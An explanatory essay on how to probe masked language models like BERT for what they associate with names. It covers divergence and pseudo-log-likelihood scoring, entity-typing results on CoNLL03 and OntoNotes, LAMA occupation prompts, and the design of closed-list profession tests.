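In one set of sentences, BERT fills in what people buy in different US states. Cattle and horses are top predictions for some states, while for New York it predicts clothes, books and art. BERT also predicts that people named Elsie are older than people named Lauren, and it predicts more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane. Pearce notes that both patterns match real differences, since Elsies tend to be older and the jobs BERT links to feminine names employ more women.

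The predicted birth years are also flawed, because 1800, 1900 and 2000 are among the top predictions even though people aren't more likely to be born at the turn of a century. Round numbers are more common in the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT learned from. Anyone reading the top prediction for Elsie alone would mistake a pattern in the training text for an association with Elsie. Comparing Elsie with Lauren removes some of this bias, because it affects both names.

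A second limit appears when Pearce adds a year to the start of the sentence. BERT's predicted gap between men and women narrows by about the same amount for every job between 1908 and 2018. The real changes were uneven, and accounting went from mostly men to mostly women. Pearce suggests too little training data, too small a model and too coarse a method as possible causes.

The essay also describes Zari, a version of BERT that researchers trained on extra sentences with gendered nouns swapped, such as "gentleman" for "lady". Zari gives doctors and nurses an equal chance of being "he" or "she". But the researchers did not swap names, and the link between masculine names and doctors weakened only slightly. A model's predictions for pronouns are thus a poor guide to its predictions for names.

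To put a single number on the difference between two names, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write *p* for the first name's predicted distribution, *q* for the second's and *m* for the average of the two:

m(w) = ( p(w) + q(w) ) / 2

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(w) ln( p(w) / m(w) ) + ½ Σ q(w) ln( q(w) / m(w) )

Each half measures how far one distribution is from the average. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats and ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they have no words in common. *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2023) uses base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1.

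The invented numbers for the known person and Munich can serve again, with all the remaining words as a third group, 0.87 for the person and 0.48 for Munich:

| Group | Known person | Munich | Average | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person words | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.020 |
| Place words | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.152 |
| All other words | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.675 | 0.029 |

The total divergence is about 0.20 nats out of a maximum of 0.69, and place words account for three quarters of it. Grouping words into categories cannot raise the divergence, so the value for the full vocabulary would be at least as high.

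The divergence shows that two predictions differ, but not in which direction, and it gives most weight to words with large probabilities. The divergence from the hidden-name prediction is 0.17 for Munich, 0.008 for the known person and 0.0004 for the obscure name. The known person's value is small even though the name made person words six times as likely relative to place words. The log-odds are therefore better for deciding between categories, and the divergence is better for detecting whether a name changes the prediction at all.

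Researchers can also compute the divergence over only a chosen list of words. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) searches for prompts that make a model's predictions for "he" and "she" differ most on a list of stereotyped words such as "manager" and "receptionist". It builds the prompts one word at a time from the 5,000 most common words in Wikipedia, keeping those with the highest divergence at each step. This suits the paper's aim of finding bias in order to remove it, but choosing templates for names this way would exaggerate the differences between them, because the search selects whichever wording separates the names most.

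### Category words that span several pieces

All the scores so far require each listed word to be a single entry in the model's vocabulary, but many useful words are not. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) checked the names of 194 countries and found that cased BERT splits 32% of them, uncased BERT 27% and RoBERTa 88%. Cased BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "##go", while uncased BERT has it as a single entry.

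Dropping the split words is the easiest solution, and it has little effect for broad categories because "city", "person" and "company" are common words. It causes problems for finer attributes and when comparing models, since each model would lose different words.

Another option is to use several blanks. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) puts as many [MASK] tokens in the prompt as the phrase has pieces, and computes a separate Jensen-Shannon divergence for each length. This makes sense because changing the number of blanks changes the prompt, so probabilities for phrases of different lengths can't simply be added.

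### Scoring whole statements

The third way is to fill in the blank with each candidate and score the whole sentence, rather than only the word in the blank. For example, the experimenter compares the scores of "Munich is a city.", "Munich is a person." and "Munich is a football player." The candidates can then be of any length.

A masked model has no direct way of giving a probability to a sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes the usual substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides each token in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results:

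PLL(S) = Σ ln P( token t | all the other tokens in S )

Masking one token at a time can inflate the scores of words that are split into several pieces. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". When only "so" is masked, "##uven" and "##ir" make it easy to predict. Each piece scores well this way, so the whole word looks probable even where it's a surprising choice. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) fixed the problem by also masking every later piece of the same word. The model then has to predict "so" with all three pieces masked, "##uven" from "so", and "##ir" from "so ##uven".

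Kauf and Ivanova tested the new method on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". Longer sentences should be less probable on average, but under the original method the score rose with the number of tokens. The new method restored the expected pattern. Hiding the whole word at every step also did so, but appeared to penalise split words too much. On a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, the new method raised the accuracy of BERT-base from 84.2% to 84.7% and that of RoBERTa-base, which splits more words, from 85.4% to 86.7%. The gains are small because the sentences in each pair are closely matched. Category words of different lengths are much less closely matched, so the new method should matter more for them. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that it doesn't remove competition between synonyms.

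Wiland and colleagues built their benchmark, BEAR, on this corrected score. Each fact comes with a set of possible answers, and the model has to give the true statement the highest score. In their example, the possible endings for "The capital of Uganda is" are Kampala (−6.2), Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8), so the model gets this fact right. The main set has 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. Most relations have up to 25 possible answers, and each answer is correct equally often, so always guessing the same one doesn't help. Random guessing scores 4.7%.

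| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (cased) | Masked | 109 million | 18.4% |
| BERT-large (cased) | Masked | 335 million | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 | Next-word | 137 million | 13.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | Next-word | 355 million | 19.0% |
| Llama 2 | Next-word | 13 billion | 66.9% |

Masked models do slightly better than next-word models of similar size, but much larger next-word models do far better than either. Accuracy also depends on the prompt's wording. For one relation about capitals, BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of … is …" to one about a "governmental seat".

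In their checks, averaging the token scores did worse than adding them up, because the last pieces of a long word are nearly certain and raise its average. Scoring only the answer's tokens, with the rest of the sentence visible, also did significantly worse than scoring the whole statement. For a one-piece answer, the answer-only score is the same as the probability at a blank. Scoring the whole statement probably does better because it also measures how well the answer predicts the other words. "Kampala" makes "Uganda" easier to guess, just as "city" might make "Munich" easier to guess.

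Getting that extra information takes much more computation. A statement of eight tokens with 25 possible answers takes 200 runs of a masked model, compared with one for a blank. For broad categories, whose words are mostly single tokens, the blank is usually good enough.

Statement scores from masked models are also unreliable as measures of confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, the follow-up to BEAR from January 2026, tested whether models that look sure of an answer are more often right. It turns the scores of all the candidate statements into probabilities with a softmax and compares three measures of confidence:

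- Base: the probability of the best answer.
- Margin: the best answer's probability minus the second-best's.
- Average: the mean of the base confidence over five wordings of the statement, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer.

To score each measure, the study sorts the predictions by confidence into 20 equal-sized groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfect score is zero, and the study treats anything below 0.1 as good.

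| Model | Type | Accuracy | Base | Margin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (cased) | Masked | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| OPT-125M | Next-word | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-word | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |

BERT-base was right 18% of the time, so a gap of 0.454 between its confidence and accuracy implies an average confidence of roughly 64%. Most models were overconfident, and masked models were more overconfident than next-word models of similar accuracy. ModernBERT-large, though years newer, was barely more accurate than RoBERTa-large, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, particularly after averaging over five prompt wordings.

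*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* attributes the gap between the two kinds of model mainly to masked models' lack of a true sentence probability. The pseudo-log-likelihood probably adds to the problem by counting the same association more than once, since "city" helps to predict "Munich" and "Munich" helps to predict "city". A softmax over BERT's statement scores can rank the categories for a name, but a result of 0.9 for "city" doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. For BERT-base, the gap also grew as the first few wrong answers were added, then levelled off at 15 to 20 options. A confidence figure from a choice between person and place therefore can't be applied to a longer list of categories.

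## Testing whether a model separates people, places and organisations

Once there is a rule for turning predictions into categories, the coarse test is simple. The experimenter puts many names through a template and counts how often each one ends up in the right category. Davody and colleagues did this on a large scale by turning "[X] is a [MASK]" into a program that labels names in news articles. Because they wanted a practical tool, their scores reflect several other things besides BERT's ability to tell a person from a place.

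### Labelling names in news articles

The program first finds names using a part-of-speech tagger, separate software that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. It treats consecutive proper nouns as one name. It then adds the template after the original sentence and gives the name the category of the listed word to which BERT gives the highest probability in the blank. For Munich, that word was "city", the only one of BERT-large's top five words on any list.

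The word lists matter because the labels "location", "person" and "organization" are improbable after "is a" for almost any name. With the labels alone, which label is most probable may depend more on how often each one follows "is a" in ordinary text than on the name.

Davody and colleagues tested the program on CoNLL03, a collection of 1990s newswire stories in which annotators labelled names as people, locations, organisations or miscellaneous. The table breaks the overall F1 scores down by category, in per cent.

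| Model | Person | Location | Organisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80 | 69 | 42 | 60 |
| RoBERTa | 73 | 65 | 43 | 59 |
| XLNet | 57 | 58 | 34 | 49 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 42 | 13 | 36 |

Systems trained on labelled articles reached about 95% at the time. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) retrained three of the best and got between 93.6% and 94.4%.

### What the scores include

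BERT's 60% does not mean that it put 60% of the names in the right category. A name counts as correct only if the program both found it and labelled it correctly. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2C / (M + K)

where C is the number of correct names, M the number the program marked and K the number in the answer key. If the program finds names with an F1 of *f*, and gives a share *a* of those it finds the right category, its final score is *a* × *f*.

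Davody and colleagues do not report *f*, but Riaz, Dumitru and Surdeanu (2024), in *ELLEN*, tested a similar rule on CoNLL03. Their rule looks for runs of proper nouns, optionally joined by a preposition, and it found names with an F1 of 88%. If Davody and colleagues' tagger did about as well, BERT correctly categorised roughly two thirds of the names it was given (0.60 / 0.88 = 0.68), and even perfect labelling would have scored only about 88%.

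The program also has no "none of these" option, so if the tagger picks out a sporting event, which belongs in the miscellaneous category, the rule still has to choose one of its lists. Some of the score may come from the original sentence, which stays in the prompt.

### Fifteen wordings

Davody and colleagues ran BERT with 15 templates on CoNLL03 and on OntoNotes 5.0, a more varied collection that includes broadcasts, magazines, telephone conversations and web text. They scored the same three categories on both.

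| Template | Person | Location | Organisation | Overall, CoNLL03 | Overall, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A [MASK] like [X]. | 81 | 70 | 54 | 63 | 54 |
| Many people consider [X] to be a [MASK]. | 82 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 56 |
| A [MASK] like [X] is often mentioned in conversations. | 76 | 73 | 48 | 62 | 53 |
| [X] is a [MASK]. | 80 | 69 | 42 | 60 | 57 |
| [X] is well-known to be a [MASK]. | 76 | 67 | 47 | 60 | 55 |
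| [X] is an example of a [MASK]. | 81 | 66 | 44 | 59 | 56 |
| [X] is a common [MASK] known to many people. | 83 | 61 | 41 | 59 | 56 |
| [X] was a [MASK]. | 72 | 60 | 48 | 57 | 55 |
| [X] would be a [MASK]. | 73 | 62 | 51 | 57 | 54 |
| [X] is an instance of a [MASK]. | 82 | 63 | 39 | 57 | 54 |
| [X] denotes a [MASK]. | 71 | 60 | 41 | 55 | 54 |
| This [MASK], [X], is worth discussing. | 57 | 60 | 34 | 49 | 50 |
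| [X] a [MASK]. | 65 | 52 | 35 | 47 | 52 |
| There are many [MASK]s but [X] stands out nevertheless. | 15 | 57 | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| [X] [MASK]. | 7 | 46 | 35 | 31 | 38 |

The first eleven wordings score between 55% and 63% on CoNLL03 and between 53% and 57% on OntoNotes. Davody and colleagues concluded that the wording matters little as long as it sounds natural. That holds for the overall score, but the organisation score ranges from 39% to 54% across the same eleven wordings.

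The two worst templates fail mainly on people. When the blank directly follows "Merkel", it would most naturally be a verb or another part of the name, so "woman" and "person" are unlikely predictions. Davody and colleagues suggest that "There are many [MASK]s" contrasts the name with the blank, which makes them harder to connect. The fixed "s" may matter too, because "man" and "woman" don't form their plurals that way, while "town", "region" and "state" do. Neither explanation is complete, since on OntoNotes the same template scores only six points lower on people than "[X] is a [MASK]".

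With "[X] is a [MASK]", BERT's person score falls from 80% on CoNLL03 to 49% on OntoNotes, while its location score rises slightly, from 69% to 71%. The model, template and method are the same, so the 80% score depends heavily on the texts and how annotators labelled them. Davody and colleagues don't explain the drop, but OntoNotes has 18 categories, and if the test kept names of products, laws and works of art, the program would have had to label them as people, places or organisations.

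### Why organisations are harder

Organisations scored lowest on CoNLL03 with each of the eleven natural wordings. One cause is that teams are named after cities and companies after their founders. Riaz and colleagues needed a special rule to count "Walt Disney" followed by "Inc." as a company.

This problem is especially awkward in CoNLL03, where 101 of the 231 test documents are about sport, according to Rueda and colleagues. The annotation guidelines treat a local team as an organisation but a national team as a location, so "Japan" is a location even when it means the football team. In fixture lists such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", the answer key labels the second team as a location. Facts about Buffalo would not necessarily lead BERT to this label, whereas a trained system learns the convention from its training articles. Part of the gap between 60% and 95% therefore comes from the trained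 system having learned these conventions.

*CleanCoNLL* (2023), a corrected version of the collection, labels national teams as organisations. It also lists mistakes in the original, such as confusing a "Florence" with the city and labelling a racehorse called Mind Games as a person.

Another cause is that organisations have no everyday word as general as "man" or "city". An organisation may be a bank, party, newspaper, club, airline or university, but Davody and colleagues' list contained only "organization", "community", "department", "association", "company" and "team". If BERT's top guess for a name is "bank", that guess is ignored, and the category depends on the listed word that BERT ranks highest. Davody and colleagues did find that almost any subset of their words performed fairly well, which suggests that the exact list matters less than expected. But testing subsets doesn't show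 how adding "bank" or "club" would affect the results.

The surrounding sentence can sometimes show that a place name refers to a team. *Ontology-Guided and Pre-Trained Language Model Assisted Fine-Grained Entity Typing* (Komarlu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who hurt her hamstring "against Utah last Saturday". An earlier system that relied on the name itself labelled Utah a location. The paper's system used BERT's guesses for a blank beside the name, which included "team" and "opponent", and labelled Utah a sports team.

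### How much the sentence contributes

If the surrounding sentence can correct a misleading name, it can also supply most of the evidence for the category. Riaz and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the sentence contributes, because one part of their system hides the name completely. An expert first chose ten example names for each category, such as Clinton and Yeltsin for people, and Germany and Japan for locations. The program replaces each name in the text with as many blanks as the name has pieces. It then tries every example of the same length, averages the probabilities of its pieces, and assigns the category of the example with the highest average. For "John Doe is happy", the highest average might go to "Dole", which also has two pieces, and the program would then choose person.

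On CoNLL03's development articles, this scored 74% for people, 52% for locations, 43% for organisations and 56% overall, including the miscellaneous category. Davody and colleagues reported 80%, 69% and 42% for the same three types when BERT could see the name. The two experiments used different models, articles and ways of finding names, so small differences between their scores mean nothing. The program that never sees the name did about as well on organisations and nearly as well on people. Seeing the name seems to help much only for locations.

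Riaz and colleagues used these guesses to train a larger system, which reached 77% on the test articles with no labelled examples beyond the 40 names. Leaving the guesses out lowered its score on the development articles from 73.5% to 67.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Over 30% of the full system's errors on those articles came from confusing organisations and locations.

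Hiding the name works only if the program scores names at the blank. Komarlu and colleagues hid "Wrigley Field" in a sentence about a standing ovation and looked for category words among BERT's predictions. The predictions were "This", "That", "Him", "Me" and "It", because a word that can replace a name is usually a pronoun or another name. On OntoNotes, with 89 possible types and the names located in advance, this method had an F1 of 7%. Keeping the name and adding a list pattern raised F1 to 56–61%.

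Rajasekharan (2020), in *Unsupervised NER using BERT*, used BERT's raw predictions to label entities. In a January 2022 version, he collected two separate sets of predictions for each name, one with the name hidden in its sentence and one from a template containing the name but no other context, such as "Parkinson's is a [MASK]". To turn predicted words into categories, he labelled about 9,300 words of cased BERT-base's vocabulary by hand, then extended the labels to almost all the rest based on the similarity of their vectors.

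His examples show when the context is enough to identify a name's category and when the name itself is needed. If a sentence says that someone who works for a company suffers from a disease, swapping "Lou Gehrig" and "Parkinson" also swaps their categories, because the context determines which is the person and which is the disease. In "I met my ___ friends at the pub", "New York", a company or "two" would all fit, so only the name can identify the category.

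The method works poorly when neither the predicted words nor the vocabulary vectors separate two categories. In the 2020 version, BERT-large could not distinguish genes from proteins. The words it predicted for the two overlapped too much, and their vectors in the model's vocabulary were no easier to separate. Rajasekharan suggested further training on biomedical text, or a new model with its own vocabulary.

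The 2022 version added a model trained on biomedical text and covered 69 types, but similar problems remained. In a sentence about the effect of the gene ADIPOQ on glucose, the top category for ADIPOQ was drug at 52%, ahead of gene at 23%, because a drug would fit the same sentence. Drugs and hazardous substances such as asbestos are hard to separate for the same reason. On a corrected version of CoNLL03, the method did much worse than trained systems and worst on organisations, which Rajasekharan attributes to short sports reports where a name could equally be a place or a team.

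### Masked predictions since 2024

Recent work still uses the blank to find out what kind of thing a name refers to, but often without reading the predicted words. In *Unsupervised Open-World Information Extraction From Unstructured and Domain-Specific Document Collections*, Genest (2024) used almost the same prompt as Davody and colleagues, the original sentence followed by "[X] is a [MASK]". His program groups names whose BERT vectors at the blank lie close together, rather than looking up words on a list. This avoids having to choose category words or know the categories in advance.

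Genest measured how well the groups matched human labels on 13 datasets, using a score that is near 0 for random groups and 100 for perfect ones. With the names supplied and no extra training, BERT scored from 11 on a restaurant dataset to 56 on a science one. These datasets have between 5 and 23 types each, so the task requires finer distinctions than telling people from places. Tuning BERT on the four categories of CoNLL03 raised the scores by 13 points on average, even though most of the new types were not among the four. *OWNER* (Genest, Portier and colleagues, 2025) continued the work on recognising names without a fixed set of types.

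*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives masked models a sentence, a name from it and a numbered list of categories, and asks for the number of the matching category. *Estranged Predictions* (2025) uses a method closer to the original probe, but tests ordinary nouns. It hides words such as "human", "animal" and "machine" in two collections of texts and records the model's five most probable replacements, to see how clearly the model separates these categories.

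Larger models are replacing smaller ones for practical labelling. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) gives a large language model a written definition of each category, which can specify in advance whether "budget-friendly" counts as a price. It beat the best earlier methods by an average of 7.9 F1 points on two groups of datasets that Genest also used. Davody and colleagues used word lists because a label alone describes a category poorly, and definitions are another way to address that problem.

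### What counts as a pass

Davody and colleagues did not compare their scores with those from a baseline prompt that hides the name, which a probe needs. In their format, the baseline would be "I would like to visit [MASK] next week. [MASK] is a [MASK].", with the category read from the last blank.

The design for comparing people with places leaves out the context sentence, which makes the baseline simpler. The experimenter can add organisations as a third group of 100 one-word names, matched in the same way. This group must leave out ambiguous names such as Chelsea and Ford. It must also leave out Honda, which is on Riaz and colleagues' list of unambiguous organisations but is also the founder's surname. To extend the corrected score to three categories, the experimenter divides the total probability of each category's list by the same total with the name hidden, then picks the category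 with the largest ratio.

With the name hidden, the model makes the same prediction for every name of a given length, so the uncorrected rule puts them all in one category. If the three groups are equal in size and matched on length, this gives a baseline of one third correct. Each category also needs its own result, because an average can hide poor performance on one of them. BERT scored 60% overall on CoNLL03, but 80% for people and 42% for organisations.

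There is no agreed pass mark, but with 50 names per category held back for the final test, about 24 correct in each category seems a reasonable minimum. Random guessing would get about 17 right, and would get 24 or more only about 2% of the time. Davody and colleagues' natural templates also differed by up to 15 points within a category, so a smaller margin over chance could come from the choice of wording. Fifteen points above one third is also about 24 out of 50.

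Reaching that minimum shows only that the predictions contain some information about the category, since the model still gets half the names wrong. A stricter mark, such as 40 out of 50 for each category, seems reasonable for saying that a model separates the three categories, and the model should reach it with every template. The experimenter should drop unnatural templates such as "[X] [MASK]." before the test, using the names set aside for adjustments.

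A model may well pass on people and places but not on organisations. The experimenter should then report that it separates people from places, and include a table of the categories it put the organisations in. If it classified most of them as places, the names may be ambiguous, and the experimenter should check them before attributing the errors to the model.

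## Testing whether a model separates professions

In a test of people against places, "man" is a good prediction for Beethoven because it is on the person list, but it can't separate musicians from politicians, since it fits both. When every name refers to a person, the most probable words at the blank can be the same for all of them, and the words that would separate the professions may rank much lower. A score based only on the top word can then miss a distinction that the model makes. It can also favor a prompt that produces the same common job for everyone. Both problems appear in the LAMA results for occupation.

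### From 0.6% to 14.7% on LAMA

LAMA's template for occupation is "[X] is a [MASK] by profession". Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) report in *AUTOPROMPT* that BERT-base had a P@1 of 0.63% with this template, or about six right answers in nearly 1,000.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, suspected that wordings like this one caused low scores. They generated alternatives by paraphrasing existing prompts and collecting phrases from Wikipedia, then kept the wording that worked best on a separate set of facts. Their best single wordings raised BERT-base's average across all LAMA relations from 31.1% to 34.1%, but the score on occupation was 0.0%.

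Shin and colleagues used a program to choose the words of the prompt, with other people's occupations as training examples. It found "[X] supporters studied politicians musician turned [MASK]", which scored 14.72%. This looks like evidence that BERT already had the information and needed a better prompt.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that with that prompt BERT predicted "politician", the most common occupation in the training examples, more than 95% of the time. They also tuned a prompt for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights. It scored 14.3% on occupation, and all its right answers were "politician". A prompt can therefore score about 14% by giving everyone the same job. Shin and colleagues had warned that searched prompts often just make the most common label more probable.

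Zhong and colleagues' method, which tunes vectors instead of choosing words, reached 35.7% with the pretrained BERT. But a randomly initialized network reached 26.4% when they trained all its weights on the same examples, so much of the 35.7% could come from patterns in the examples. The manual prompt's 0.63%, on the other hand, may reflect an awkward question more than a lack of information in the model.

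### Popular people, and any of their jobs

Untuned prompts can do much better than 0.63%. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, tested BERT-large on about 200 popular people, chosen partly by their number of Twitter followers. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the person's occupations in Wikidata. Before scoring, they removed function words and other unsuitable predictions. The table shows P@1 in per cent for some of the 50 prompts they wrote for occupation.

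| Template | With a full stop | Without |
|---|---|---|
| [X] is a well-known [MASK] | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| [X] is an [MASK] | 54.5 | 11.0 |
| [X] is a [MASK] | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| [X] worked as a professional [MASK] | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| [X] was a [MASK] | 13.0 | 33.0 |
| [X] is a [MASK] by profession | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| [X]'s profession is [MASK] | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The prompts that contain the word "profession" did badly, perhaps because ordinary text seldom states a job that way. Adding "well-known" probably helps because it leads the model to fill the blank with whatever made the person famous.

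Adding a full stop changed the score for "[X] is a [MASK]" by one point and the score for "[X] is an [MASK]" by more than 40. The direction of the effect also varied, as "[X] was a [MASK]" scored 20 points higher without the full stop. Experimenters should therefore choose the punctuation before the test and keep it the same throughout.

The score for "[X] is an [MASK]." probably overstates how well the model separates professions. The article "an" makes "singer" and "politician" unlikely and favours words such as "actor", "author" and "artist", which are often right for celebrities, so the prompt could score well by giving most people the same answer. When Singhania and colleagues scored it on finding all of a person's jobs, it recovered 15% of them, compared with 33% for "[X] is a well-known [MASK]."

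For that harder task, Singhania and colleagues went down BERT's ranked list of words for each person and cut it off where F1 was highest. This requires knowing the answers, so the resulting F1 is an upper bound. It was 33.2% for the best of their own prompts and 44.9% for paraphrased prompts from Jiang and colleagues, whose wording had scored 0.0% on LAMA. When Singhania and colleagues chose the cut-off using data from other people, F1 for their own prompt fell to 27.3%.

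Within Singhania and colleagues' study, the rise from 8.0% to 59.0% comes from wording, because the model, people and scoring stayed the same. The difference between 59.0% and LAMA's 0.63% should not be attributed to wording, because LAMA used BERT-base, a different set of people and a rule that accepts only one stored occupation per fact, and did not filter predictions in a comparable way. Even the wording the two studies share, "by profession", scored 0.63% in LAMA and 8.0% in Singhania and colleagues' study.

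### Why the right job may not come first

Some predictions are true but too general to name a profession. For Donald Trump, BERT-large's six most probable words after filtering were "politician", "american", "speaker", "name", "personality" and "person". "American" and "person" are both accurate, but if either came first, a probe that scores only the top word would count it as a failure, even if "politician" were second.

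Singhania and colleagues found that BERT also gave a high probability only to common professions, which lowered its scores for occupation. The specific word can appear in the predictions but rank below other words. For the fantasy writer George R. R. Martin, BERT ranked "novelist" after "author", "historian", "writer", "scholar" and "biologist", in that order.

Many people have several jobs. Wikidata lists 17 occupations for Trump and 15 for the biologist Richard Dawkins. BERT ranked "author" first for Dawkins, with a probability of 0.0024, and "biologist" second with 0.0019. If a dataset stores only "biologist" as the answer, BERT's top answer counts as wrong, although Dawkins is also an author. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring uses one correct answer even where several exist.

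Some job titles are too long for a single-token blank. LAMA avoids this problem by including only single-token answers, which excludes "film director". Across the seven relations that Singhania and colleagues tested, 28% of the correct answers never appeared among BERT's candidates. Some of these were probably job titles longer than one token.

In the five occupation examples that Singhania and colleagues give, the top word never had a probability above 0.0032, while in their musical instrument examples it was always at least 0.28. The instrument prompt ends with "which is an instrument", which restricts the answer, whereas the occupation prompt, "[X] is a well-known [MASK]", allows many kinds of answer. The occupation prompt also has no full stop, so the model may have given much of the probability to punctuation, which the filter would have removed.

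Small changes in wording can also change which job a model predicts most often. Zhong and colleagues give an example from a similar relation, the position a person holds. Given the same names, BERT predicted "bishop" for 9.5% of people with the prompt "[X] has the position of [MASK]" and for 50.9% with "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". Only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

Finally, the model may have seen too little about the person. Singhania and colleagues found that BERT tended to do better on popular subjects. Most of the evidence on this from 2025 and 2026 concerns next-word models.

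### Famous and obscure people in 2025 and 2026

Current commercial models can usually identify the professions of very famous people. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, took 995 of the people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views in the year to October 2026. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each name on its own and asked them to choose an occupation from 16 classes or answer "cannot determine". The models recognised 93% to 99% of the people and chose the right occupation for 91% to 93% of those they recognised.

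Gemini claimed to recognise 20% of invented names matched to the real ones on region and gender, GPT-5.6 Luna 14%, and Claude 5%. A model's claim to know a person is therefore weak evidence that it does, and a test of professions needs invented names too.

In another experiment, Wang and Song showed the models short texts that gave no hint of a job, such as "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", and told them to use only the text. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the person's remembered occupation in 17% of cases. It never did so for invented names, or for names that shared only the celebrity's first name or surname, so the prediction depended on the particular person. A probe of professions should try to establish this. The other two models always answered that they could not tell.

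Less famous people are much harder for models. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small next-word models on English Wikipedia alone and labelled every entity mentioned in each passage, so they could count how often a subject and the correct answer had appeared together in training. They tested the models on incomplete sentences made from PopQA, a set of questions about many kinds of facts involving some 11,000 entities. Accuracy was 7.4% overall but 66% where subject and answer had often appeared together. Larger models, with up to a billion parameters, did better than smaller ones on pairs that shared at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer pairs.

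The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page did. For a test of professions, this suggests counting the passages that mention Merkel, to measure how familiar the name is, and the passages that contain both "Merkel" and "politician", to measure how often the model could have learned the answer.

In *REAP*, Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026) used a much larger next-word model, with 24 billion parameters, and wrote separate prompts for each relation. The model's average F1 was 0.95 for the countries that border a given country, but only 0.53 for the city where a person died. For a living person, the correct answer was an empty field. They list little-known subjects as a remaining limitation.

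None of these studies tested a masked model on professions. ModernBERT recalled facts only slightly better than RoBERTa, which gives little reason to expect newer masked models to separate professions much better.

### A closed list of professions

A better test ranks the right profession against a fixed set of other professions, which excludes answers like "man", "person" and "American". Wiland and colleagues used this format for facts in BEAR.

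The experimenter first chooses professions, such as politician, singer, painter and chemist. Each word must be a single token in every tested model's vocabulary. No profession should include another, so "musician" and "singer" can't both be on the list. All the words should take the article "a", which rules out "actor" and "author". It makes sense to begin with very different professions and move on to more similar ones, such as singer and pianist, only if the model passes.

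The next step is to find 100 people for each profession, leaving out anyone who fits two of them. Full names are acceptable here because every group has them, and few surnames identify one person. As in the coarse test, the groups should match in number of name pieces and in how often the names occur in Wikipedia. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a subject's popularity on Wikipedia closely tracks how often it appears in training text, so page views can be used if counts are unavailable.

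The groups should also match in gender, nationality and period. BERT links first names to jobs by gender, so if most of the singers were women and most of the chemists men, the model could separate the groups without any information about the individuals. A further 100 names, invented on the same pattern, show what the model predicts when a name belongs to no real person.

To score a name *x*, the experimenter reads the probability of each profession *c* at the blank and divides it by the probability of the same word with the name hidden:

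lift(c, x) = ln( P(c | x) / P(c | ∅) )

As in the corrected log-odds, ∅ marks the prompt with the name hidden. The division offsets BERT's preference for common jobs. In this invented example, the name belongs to a chemist:

| Word | With the name | Name hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| man (not on the list) | 0.080 | 0.060 | 1.3 |
| politician | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.25 |
| singer | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
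| chemist | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 12 |
| painter | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |

P@1 counts this as a failure because "man" is the most probable word. Within the closed list, "chemist" ranks third by raw probability but first by lift, since the name made it 12 times as probable. Lift can exaggerate tiny changes, such as a fourfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.00004 that may mean nothing, so it's best to report the raw rank as well.

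With four professions, random guessing puts the right one first 25% of the time and gives it an average rank of 2.5. Always answering "politician" also scores 25% overall, but it gets every politician right and everyone else wrong. Each profession therefore needs its own result. Jiang and colleagues similarly changed LAMA's scoring by computing accuracy for each possible answer and then averaging. This lowered the score for always giving the most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%.

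If the experimenter keeps 50 names per profession for the final test, random guessing would get 12 or 13 right on average, and 20 or more only about 1.4% of the time. Twenty correct answers in each profession is a reasonable minimum for claiming that the predictions carry some information about the job. Claiming that the model separates the professions should require far more, such as the 40 out of 50 suggested for coarse categories.

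The templates can come from the prompts that worked for Singhania and colleagues:

- "[X] is a well-known [MASK]."
- "[X] is a [MASK] for a living.", which scored 53% in their test.
- "[X] is a [MASK]."

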